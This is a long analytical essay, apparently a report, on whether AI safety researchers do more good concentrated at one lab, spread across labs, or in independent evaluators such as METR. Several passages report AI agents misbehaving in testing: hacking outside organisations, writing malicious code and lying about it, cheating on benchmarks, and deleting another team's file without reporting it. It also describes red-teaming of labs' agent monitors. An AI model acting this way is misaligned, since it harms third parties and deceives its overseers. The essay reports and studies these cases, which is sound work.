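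Wiblin then asked how much Anthropic's influence matters if the least careful frontier lab determines the outcome. One reckless company could build a model that escapes control, and a terrorist could look for the model with the fewest safeguards. Karnofsky agreed that this would be a serious problem if Anthropic's practices stayed at Anthropic. If they spread to most of the leading labs, he expects the safer labs' AI systems to have most of the resources and to help detect and stop the dangerous ones, much as police usually keep criminals in check despite having to follow more rules.

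If Karnofsky is right, the safety floor matters less than the earlier example of Alder, Birch and Cedar implies. That example treated the labs' accident risks as independent, but he expects careful labs to reduce the harm that a careless one can do. His argument assumes that the careless labs are behind, and he acknowledges a problem if they are not. The argument is also weak for biological weapons, where a small group might do enormous damage before anyone could respond. Karnofsky replies that this danger is still theoretical.

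### Presence

A few people might also raise the minimum standard directly by working at the careless lab. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, imagines a company that pays lip service to AI risk. Ten of its employees take seriously the possibility that its own models will work against it, but the company does not. The ten have little political capital, so their measures have to use few resources and stay out of everyone else's way. At most, they can make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them.

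Shlegeris still believes that ten thoughtful people could reduce the company's risk substantially. "Ten is much better than zero", he writes, and he wants every major AI developer to have at least some such staff. People at other labs or independent organisations who share their concerns could help by doing research that the ten can use.

The argument depends on diminishing returns. In the discussion under the post, one contributor usually advises people, depending on their skills, not to leave a company with very few safety staff. The contributor doesn't apply this advice to Anthropic, because so many others there would put reasonable precautions in place that one more person adds much less.

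Several commenters thought that Shlegeris had overestimated what ten people could do. He sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's computing power. One critic estimated about 0.3%, because ten people would be only 1% of about 1,000 researchers and the company would see their work as less useful than other research. Another thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised the alignment group that Jan Leike co-led, and said that OpenAI had not kept that promise.

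The first critic thought that a 0.3% budget was enough for useful work. That critic's main objection, based on experience at Google, was that almost anything useful disrupts other people's work, since even getting information means bothering colleagues. Other commenters added that the company might keep its teams apart, or conclude that people worried about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them. A defender of the idea agreed that at least some of the ten would need drive and political skill that are unusual among safety researchers. This leaves a narrower claim than the slogan, which is that ten people may be much better than none if they are well chosen, but may not be if they are typical.

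Karnofsky questions the assumption that a company would otherwise have no safety staff. He says that when all of a company's safety staff leave, it tends to move some of its capability researchers into safety. A newcomer may therefore only be taking a place that someone else, perhaps less committed, would have filled. He adds that people who chose a company because it needed them more seem to have been more disappointed than those who went where they would do their best work.

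He also sees a conflict between having safety researchers at less responsible labs and giving careful labs an advantage in hiring. If more than half of the best safety researchers joined the worst companies, being careful would give a lab no hiring advantage and might even put it at a disadvantage. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that eight or nine out of ten join the most responsible lab they can find and the rest go elsewhere. That would preserve most of the incentive to be careful while leaving someone at the other labs to argue for precautions that require few resources.

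If having safety-committed staff at a lab helps in the way Shlegeris hopes, the first few should make a bigger difference than a few more at a lab that already has many. The lab should take precautions that management had not planned after they arrive, and drop some of them when they leave. There have been few chances to test this so far, because hardly any safety researchers are publicly known to have moved from the leading labs to the companies with the fewest safety researchers.

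### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, which is not an AI lab, mostly studying the risks of advanced AI. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains his decision in unusual detail. He writes that the move might be the best way for him to help, but that he was not sure.

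He thought his background suited the job, and after years of writing about frontier labs from a distance, he wanted to see up close how they work. He also argues that such labs are unusually well placed to do useful things such as showing how to test for danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting regulation. He expects Anthropic to do more of this than most labs, and thinks the value of this work outweighs the harm Anthropic does by speeding up the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

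Carlsmith could be wrong about that and still be right to go. He knows safety-focused people at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be doing net harm, and he believes many of them are right to be there. He judges these choices by the effect of one person's work, as Shlegeris does with the ten.

He acknowledges serious doubts about joining Anthropic. He thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that the technology Anthropic and similar labs are building will destroy humanity's future, and he believes that no lab has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. His colleagues, salary and shares could change his opinions. He negotiated the freedom to publish on AI without approval, except when writing about his work at Anthropic, but he still expects informal pressure. Outsiders may also read his move as a stronger endorsement than he intends. He says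 he will leave if he decides the move was a mistake.

He also accepts that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who worry most about AI. They may start to think alike and grow less willing to criticise the company, and some would be more useful at a nonprofit, in government or at another lab. He has no full answer. He thinks his particular job is better done at Anthropic and sees some benefit in having colleagues who share his concerns, but otherwise accepts that his move adds to the problem.

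## The view that moves strengthen one lab and weaken another

Other people express Carlsmith's worry about crowding at Anthropic much more forcefully than he does. When a safety researcher leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, OpenAI loses someone who might have objected to a rushed release, while Anthropic already has many potential objectors and gains one more. If this happens often enough, the other labs will have hardly any dissenters left.

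In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, Mark Xu presents Google DeepMind as the neglected lab. DeepMind has many talented people and a lot of computers, so it may well build the most capable models, and it would then need a strong safety department. Xu suspects that researchers are biased toward Anthropic, whose stronger safety culture makes it a more pleasant place for them to work. He had heard that many join it without even considering DeepMind. He concedes that safety researchers at DeepMind face more politics and bureaucracy and may get less research done, but he doubts that research output is most of what a safety researcher contributes to a lab.

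Earlier hires already seem to draw later ones to Anthropic, and each departure leaves those who stay at the old lab lonelier. The bias can therefore reinforce itself, even if each person makes a sensible choice for themselves.

### A staffing example

Suppose Alder and Birch have 30 safety staff each, Cedar has 4, and a lab's safety output is the square root of its number of safety staff. The square root represents the diminishing returns that Shlegeris's argument depends on. A fifth person at Cedar adds 0.24 to its output, while a 31st at Alder adds only 0.09.

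The three labs together produce √30 + √30 + √4, or 12.95. If 14 people move from Birch to Alder, the total falls to √44 + √16 + √4, or 12.63, because Birch loses more than Alder gains. Fourteen is about as many people as OpenAI's AGI safety group lost, by Kokotajlo's estimate. Cedar's output, the lowest of the three, stays at 2.

If 5 of those 14 go to Cedar instead, the total rises to √39 + √16 + √9, or 13.24, and Cedar's output goes from 2 to 3. Birch is equally badly off either way, so whether the industry gains or loses depends on where the departing staff go.

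Adding safety researchers who might object to bad decisions probably has diminishing returns too. Suppose each researcher independently has a 5% chance of objecting to a particular bad decision. With 30 researchers at each lab, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. After the 14 move, it falls to 56% at Birch and rises to 90% at Alder, so Birch loses about twice as much as Alder gains. Birch's loss could be larger, since people who resign over safety are probably among those most willing to object.

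Actual staffing seems to be even more uneven than in the example. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, March 2026) estimated that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat, a website that discussed the column, lists the tally as 373 people at four labs and cites reports of roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. According to Mentat, the column never defined a safety role, which could mean anything from alignment research to policy. If the square-root assumption were right, one more person would add more than seven times as much to a team of 3 as to a team of 200.

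### Minimum team size

The square-root assumption may be badly wrong for small teams. A lab that wants to test every model for dangerous capabilities needs people to build the tests, run them, check suspicious results and argue with managers about what the results mean. Four people may be too few to do all that, and doing only half of it may be of very little use.

The table shows the total output of the three labs if a team below a certain size produces nothing.

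| | Alder, Birch, Cedar | No minimum | Minimum of 10 | Minimum of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any move | 30, 30, 4 | 12.95 | 10.95 | 0 |
| 14 go from Birch to Alder | 44, 16, 4 | 12.63 | 10.63 | 6.63 |
| 9 go to Alder and 5 to Cedar | 39, 16, 9 | 13.24 | 10.24 | 0 |

With a minimum of 10, sending five people to Cedar is the worst option instead of the best, because Cedar's nine still achieve nothing and Alder could have used those five. With a minimum of 40, nobody produces anything unless at least 10 of the 14 go to Alder.

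A minimum of 40 is implausible for the easy precautions Shlegeris wants his ten insiders to take, but more plausible for an ambitious research programme, such as working out how to align systems much more capable than people. So someone who mainly wants basic precautions at every lab should prefer to spread safety staff out, while someone who thinks safety depends on a research breakthrough has more reason to gather them in one place.

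Several replies to Xu favour concentration. One commenter says that strong researchers may become more productive by working together, since they learn from each other and get better feedback. The same commenter guesses that Anthropic gives its safety teams more computing power per researcher, and thinks that DeepMind's size makes it harder to influence. Another commenter, who had spent at least tens of hours trying to learn about and influence both labs, thought that a company's overall safety culture must meet a minimum standard and that neither lab met it. Anthropic seemed to this commenter close enough to reach the standard, while DeepMind did not, and having at least one good lab seemed better than having none.

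A third commenter says the answer depends on whether safety at a lab is an "O-ring" or a "Swiss-cheese" process. The first term refers to the seals on the *Challenger*, where the failure of one part destroyed the shuttle. In that case, a few good people at a careless lab may achieve nothing, because something else there will fail. In a Swiss-cheese process, a lab has several layers of protection with holes in each, and an accident happens only when the holes line up, so an extra layer helps even at a careless lab.

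One commenter doubts that the distribution of safety researchers across labs matters so much, because published alignment research is useful wherever its authors work. This is a good reply about methods, but published research doesn't replace staff who can object to a release date.

### The careful leader

Some people want the most careful lab to attract as much talent as possible. Andreas Kirsch, a machine-learning researcher, argued in June 2026 that concentrating talent is desirable because a careful leader can slow down without losing its lead. If Alder is six months ahead of its rivals, it can spend up to six months making its next model safer and still release it first. If Alder is level with Birch, each extra month of safety work puts it a month behind.

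For this to work, Alder needs a lead over other labs, managers willing to use it for safety work, and enough safety researchers to do that work well. Gathering safety staff at Alder clearly helps supply the researchers and may make managers more willing, but the lead comes mostly from capability work.

The size of the lead is a serious problem. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), by the pseudonymous critic CA23, describes Anthropic as racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then planning to pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 grants that Anthropic's commercial success gives it influence over policy and that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, but expects the lead to be less than a month. Leike's plan at OpenAI allowed four years for the alignment problem, so a pause of under a month would have to rely on AI systems doing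 most of the research very fast.

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) objects that the belief that a careful lab should lead intensifies the race. He joined Anthropic in October 2024 and resigned about three months before publishing the letter in late November. He argues that people who think their lab is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier for them to excuse safety compromises that help it stay there.

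He thinks Anthropic's strategy has drifted in this way. At first the company was unsure whether to do capability research at all. Then it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually, he writes, it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as desirable. He believes this put more pressure on OpenAI and Google to focus on the same goal.

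Zarkesh also worries that the strategy biases people's judgement. Anthropic justifies pushing ahead largely by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead, so its staff have an incentive to think badly of their rivals. He writes that biases are hard to recognise among intelligent, well-meaning colleagues who share them, and that he saw the extent of his own motivated reasoning only after he left. The square-root example leaves out this effect. If 44 people at Alder think alike, they may raise fewer distinct objections than 30 people who don't.

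Distrust between labs matters because they would have to trust each other to slow down together. Zarkesh welcomes OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well they predict text, as an act of good faith, though he admits that a rule based on them might suit OpenAI. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese report on the letter, says he criticised Amodei for writing only one sentence about an important OpenAI safety disclosure. He thinks Anthropic can hardly lead by example after alienating the people it hoped to influence. Some of those who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic left after disputes about safety, so the moves may have spread distrust along with expertise.

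Zarkesh can't show how fast OpenAI and Google would have gone without Anthropic. He also credits Anthropic with sacrifices, including letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many capability researchers to safety. The delay is some evidence that a careful lab at the front will give up part of its lead. But we can't tell from it whether Anthropic's earlier efforts to get to the front took more time from the world than the delay gives back.

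### OpenAI after the departures

If Anthropic's gains have weakened any lab, it is probably OpenAI, which supplied most of the known movers. OpenAI's safety organisation has been unstable. In 2024 it dissolved the superalignment team, which Leike had co-led. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Glaese in July 2026, the second time in less than two years that it had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Heidecke, who left after the merger, had been at OpenAI since 2021 and had run safety systems for two years. OpenAI named Saachi Jain as interim head while it looked for a replacement. In October it also fired three safety researchers, so it did not lose them to a rival's job offer.

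The merger could have given people who want to release models more power over people who test them. It could also have given safety researchers more say in how OpenAI trains its models, especially since Glaese had led its alignment work, but the organisation chart alone doesn't show which is true.

OpenAI's publications show no obvious decline in safety research. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog and 86 from Anthropic's, up to 2025, and had a language model classify them by title. The share about safety rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic. But a commenter noticed that Finke had missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, which appear only on a separate site. Another pointed out that labs publish little of their work on making frontier models more capable, so their publications are weak evidence of how they divide their effort. Finke himself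 calls the link between his count and what he wanted to know dubious.

Anthropic had hired many of OpenAI's former safety staff, but the two companies had similar trouble with their agents in 2026. In the July breakout, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), both companies reported within about a month that their models had hacked real organisations during routine tests before release. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* counts three occasions when a Claude model began attacking outside systems during an evaluation, and reports that Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning.

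Anthropic's Claude Mythos also misbehaved during testing by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* describes how the model wrote malicious code, used fake accounts to urge a developer to accept it, and then lied about what it had done. If departures caused OpenAI's incidents, we would expect the lab that received the staff to have had noticeably fewer. But the two records are hard to compare, because incidents become more likely as agents get better at hacking, and a lab that investigates thoroughly and publishes its findings will appear to have more incidents.

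### How often agents cheat

The best evidence that OpenAI has kept its ability to train well-behaved models comes from Gray Swan, an AI security startup that tests other companies' models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, includes a benchmark for reward hacking, or getting credit for a task by cheating. The benchmark reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

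The scenarios described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

Some of the results appear below. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the tracker.

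| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the 20 models tested, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. OpenAI can still train agents that rarely cheat on this benchmark, whatever it lost in 2024. The two companies had also tested each other's models in 2025, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that OpenAI's o3 came out better aligned than Claude.

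Still, a company's score can vary a lot from one model to the next. Google DeepMind's three models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and differences in its safety staff are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

OpenAI also did worse than Anthropic in tests only a few months earlier. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports AISI's results from cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs for each model. Three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, compared with 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Forkast reports that when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated before. OpenAI may have improved quickly after that, or Gray Swan's scenarios may suit its models better.

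The wording of a test's instructions can greatly change how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. With the strictest version, which listed banned behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. Asking the models afterwards does not solve the problem, because AISI found that they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Measured cheating rates therefore depend partly on testers' instructions and on how closely testers check the logs.

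The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes AISI's view that training techniques, including alignment training, strongly affect how much a model cheats. The people who chose OpenAI's techniques may have arrived after 2024 or been there all along, and they may be using methods that Leike, Schulman or Vallone left behind. A low score in 2026 is compatible with all of these explanations, and OpenAI might have scored even lower had nobody left.

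To measure the effect of the departures, researchers would need to run the same tests on models from before and after 2024, and compare OpenAI with a similar lab that neither lost nor gained many safety staff. Anthropic is a poor comparison because it hired many of the people OpenAI lost. If OpenAI fell behind Anthropic, that could mean OpenAI got worse, Anthropic got better, or both.

Cheating rates also don't measure what critics of concentration mostly fear, which is that fewer people will speak up when a lab is about to release a dangerous model. A lab could train very honest agents and still have nobody willing to delay a launch. That loss might go unnoticed for years and then matter on a single day, as it did the night before the *Challenger* launch.

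### Indian textile plants

Research outside AI offers better evidence on whether good practices survive when the people responsible for them leave. Between 2008 and 2010, Bloom and colleagues worked with a consulting firm on a randomised experiment to improve management in Indian textile companies. It involved 28 plants in 17 firms that made woven cotton fabric. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) describes what they found when they returned nine years after the experiment.

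The plants that received help later dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. Manager turnover and directors' lack of time were two of the most cited reasons. But Bloom and colleagues found that these plants were still much better managed than the control plants and performed better. The researchers assigned the help at random but not the departures, so the evidence that turnover caused plants to drop practices is weaker than the evidence that the help had lasting effects.

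The study suggests that a lab that loses safety staff would keep some of its safety practices and lose others. Tests that have become routine may continue, while a practice that depended on one person's persistence may end soon after that person leaves. Practices can also lapse when everyone stays, for instance because directors lack time for them.

The study also suggests that good practices won't reliably spread by themselves. Many spread from the experimental plants to other plants owned by the same firm, but few spread between firms, even though better management seems to have helped the plants that adopted it. Safety practices that take a lab's money or time should spread even less, and a lab that has them has more reason to drop them once the people who defended them leave. Public commitments and outside scrutiny might keep some of them in place, but the weaving firms had no equivalent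 of a published safety framework, so the study can't show how much difference one would make.

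## The view that safety staff should leave the companies for independent bodies

Other people think safety researchers should leave the labs rather than move between them. They expect researchers to do more good in organisations that don't depend on selling AI, where they can study safety without commercial pressure or check the labs' work from outside.

### Bengio's appeal

In an open letter published in October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to quit. Bengio won the Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computing, and his research helped make current AI systems possible. He thinks safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He rejects the argument that the United States must reach self-improving AI before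 China. He says each American company believes that only it would use such AI morally, and he rejects that too. He also doesn't expect regulation to arrive in time.

Bengio says he isn't judging those who stay. He grants that they have real reasons, above all that insiders have vastly more information and resources than the public, but he worries that people don't weigh those reasons honestly. For years he played down his own colleagues' warnings so he could keep doing work he loved. He now calls this motivated reasoning, and Zarkesh uses the same term for his time at Anthropic.

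Bengio is also recruiting. In June 2025 he launched a non-profit, LawZero (2025), to develop AI that is safe by design. In the letter he reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work, and says that it and similar groups lack time and "people like you". So he has a stake in the argument, as Amodei and Karnofsky do on the other side.

LawZero builds its own AI systems rather than inspecting other developers' systems. Critics doubt that its safety guarantees would hold up in practice, and think its systems may arrive too late because frontier models improve quickly and are expensive to match. A researcher who leaves Anthropic for LawZero improves safety at the least careful lab only if LawZero's design works and that lab adopts it.

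### Rogero's case against joining

Joe Rogero gives similar advice to people who haven't joined a lab yet. When software engineers ask him whether they should work at one, he always says no, even if they plan to work only on safety. He argues that the labs' main product is research that makes models more capable, and that most of their safety work either contributes to that research or serves as an excuse for it. He cites RLHF as an example because it was a breakthrough for commercial chatbots. He credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with important alignment research, but thinks one more researcher would add little to it. He also warns that a lab may forbid its staff to take what they learn elsewhere.

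Some people join a lab so they can raise the alarm if they see something terrible. Rogero doubts this will work for a newcomer. He expects labs to reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, some of whom already say in private that they would speak out. A whistleblower probably gets only one chance, since the lab can then keep that person away from sensitive research. Someone saving that chance may wait too long. The evidence may also fail to convince outsiders, even if it seems damning inside the lab.

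He suggests that people work on policy instead, or join a research group that isn't trying to build AGI. One group he names is Redwood Research, where Buck Shlegeris argues for keeping a few safety staff inside careless labs.

### Coxon, Benton and Robinson

Three people who left in the late summer and autumn of 2026 illustrate different versions of this choice. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had also worked at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized" what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were caught in a race to be first. He concluded that neither company was acting responsibly. If he is right, Anthropic's stronger safety culture affected what its staff believed more than how fast the company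 moved.

Coxon worked on pretraining, not safety, and according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he decided to leave the industry altogether. His departure therefore deprived Anthropic of some capability work without helping a competitor. When someone like Leike quits, the lab loses safety work instead, so the case for leaving is much stronger for people in Coxon's job than for people in Leike's.

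Antonin (2026) reports in *Good people refuse to do bad things* that Coxon's resignation drew more than 115 million views, and notes that he left two months before his shares vested, which made it harder to accuse him of promoting the company. Two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, then publicly confirmed some of what he had said while they were still working there. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Staff can evidently say alarming things from inside Anthropic, though these two spoke up in response to someone who had left.

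Joe Benton left a safety research job at Anthropic and joined METR to help show that independent checks are possible. He thinks that competition pushes every frontier lab to underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. He would like AI progress to go no faster than it does now, but doubts that politicians will act while only the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. His move took a safety researcher from Anthropic, but it also gave METR someone who knows how a lab's safety team works.

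David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in early October. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports Robinson's view that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error and that this no longer works as models grow more capable. He wants AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. AI companies don't know how to do this, he wrote, "but other people do". OpenAI replied that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers. That same week it shelved the launch of a model that had failed the company's safety tests, so its internal checks could still stop a release.

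### What people give up by leaving

A lab can replace people who leave, as Karnofsky pointed out. Halberstadt (2026) argues in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that this is a reason to stay, because the replacements will be just as good but won't care about the risk of extinction. This is plausible for ordinary engineering jobs, but less so for someone like Andrea Vallone, whose experience few others had. However, the lab also loses more when she leaves, which is another reason to stay.

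Halberstadt adds that people have far more influence inside a lab than outside, and that resigning, especially in coordination with colleagues, carries more weight than refusing to apply. Coxon's audience supports this. Much of an insider's influence therefore comes from being willing to leave, and Halberstadt advises people to state publicly, before they join, what would make them quit. But insiders can lose their say in a lab involuntarily, as happened to the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October.

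*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) is the longest reply to the call to quit. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", Alexander's name for the view that careful companies should stop even if their rivals don't, and that their safety-minded staff should quit whatever their role. Alexander also wants a global pause, but he thinks people should prepare for not getting one. In that case he would fall back on a plan much like Kirsch's, in which careful labs build a lead and use it for safety work, which needs strong alignment teams. Every safety researcher who quits weakens this fallback, and he thinks the resignations add little or nothing to the chance of a pause.

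Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that the fallback matters but thinks quitting loudly clearly works. He expects a reasonable amount of loud quitting to help even if the race continues, though he is unsure. The programmer Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects to the fallback itself because it has the same structure as every other plan in which the good side races to get there before the bad side.

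They disagree mainly about whether a pause is likely and whether resignations make it likelier. Someone who puts the chance of a pause at 2% should care mostly about who staffs the alignment teams when the race ends. For someone who puts it at 40%, a resignation that moves public opinion even slightly could be worth more than several years of research at a lab. Coxon's resignation got attention, but we can't tell from that alone how much it changed the odds.

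*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a company halt its capability research, move those staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if no other company follows. The company would gain safety researchers during the pause instead of losing them. Unlike resigning, which an employee can do at any time, such a pause requires a decision by the company's leaders.

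In an October 2026 reply to a critic, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei repeated that the race to the top works far better from the frontier. If so, a researcher at Anthropic would influence other labs more than the same researcher at a non-profit. That may be true of practices that labs copy from a successful competitor, but an outside body can influence labs in other ways.

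### One body, several labs

When a researcher moves from Alder to Cedar, only Cedar's staff gain a colleague to learn from. An organisation that reviewed all three labs could find a good practice at Alder and recommend it to the other two in the same month, without anyone changing employer. If it could also enforce a minimum score of 5 on the earlier scale, Cedar's score would rise from 2 to 5, and Alder's and Birch's would not change.

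METR already does some of the first part. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In October a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks on the same kind of work at OpenAI. METR says both exercises found new vulnerabilities. A tester who had seen one lab's monitoring would have known better where to look in the other's. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a larger study that covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic.

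All of this depends on the labs' consent. If Alder and Birch let the reviewers in and Cedar doesn't, the floor stays at 2. The large study covered the four companies with the most publicly known safety staff and did not include xAI.

An independent body with access to several labs also accumulates their secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a more successful attack could leak capability knowledge from several labs at once.

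Outside bodies may also be less independent than they look. Douglas (2026) argues in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* that people in AI safety put too much effort into winning the labs' trust and too little into holding them to account. He has heard of people applying for safety fellowships mainly as a quick way into a lab, and he thinks junior researchers hold back criticism. He expects the problem to get worse as more of the field's money comes from Anthropic's employees and OpenAI's foundation. A researcher who leaves a lab for a non-profit may therefore still depend on the goodwill of people at that lab.

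### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving outside evaluators the employee-like access Amodei had promised, starting with a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. The access is meant to give outsiders the information that Bengio lists among the reasons to stay. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic writes that it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own, and that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. It is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

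*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, but that Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive information. In November, OpenAI announced a similar scheme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

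Two METR reports from 5 November illustrate what such access produces. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An employee could have raised the same doubt internally, but the public might never have heard about it.

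The other report had much larger gaps. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to say so, and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other AI developers. Redaction can keep such details from rivals, which is an advantage of outside assessment over staff moves, since someone who joins a rival remembers them. But it also keeps other labs from learning any safety lessons in the evidence.

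A month before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company can't take away. He also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. He thought METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors. The criticism of METR's authority is the hardest to answer, because METR could hire more people and move to another building, but it can't give itself a legal right to enter a lab.

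### The nuclear industry's institute

Robinson is right that others have had to solve a similar problem. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, so little harm followed. The lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a valve stuck open there too, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the reactor's core melted.

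Nine months later the companies that owned nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered submarine, and many of its early staff were also veterans of the nuclear navy. They brought strict habits of training, procedure and personal responsibility. These people carried a safety culture into another industry, but they worked from a central body with access to every plant rather than taking jobs at one company.

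INPO regularly reviews each nuclear plant with teams that include staff from other plants. Plant owners also lend employees to INPO, typically for a year or two. Both groups return to their jobs knowing more about how others work, so no plant has to lose its best people permanently. The AI schemes have no equivalent. METR's evaluators can move between labs, but OpenAI doesn't send its testers to review Anthropic.

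INPO also grades the plants. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's own insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. But the public doesn't see the reports. METR's work at Anthropic is more public, even with the redactions.

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the end of the 1990s, and no commercial reactor in the country has had a core meltdown since Three Mile Island. How much of this INPO caused is hard to say, because the government tightened its rules at the same time, operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. Every owner joined INPO, so there are no plants outside it for comparison. INPO also didn't prevent every serious lapse. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve, discovered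 that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

INPO had advantages that AI assessors lack. In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies, so a plant in Ohio lost no customers by helping one in Pennsylvania. Utilities also had a strong reason to help each other, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI labs share some of that danger, but they compete directly, and Anthropic's redactions show how much competition limits what an assessor can pass on. INPO kept working after some states opened their electricity markets in the 1990s, so a lack of competition may not be essential, but by then its practices had been established for nearly twenty years.

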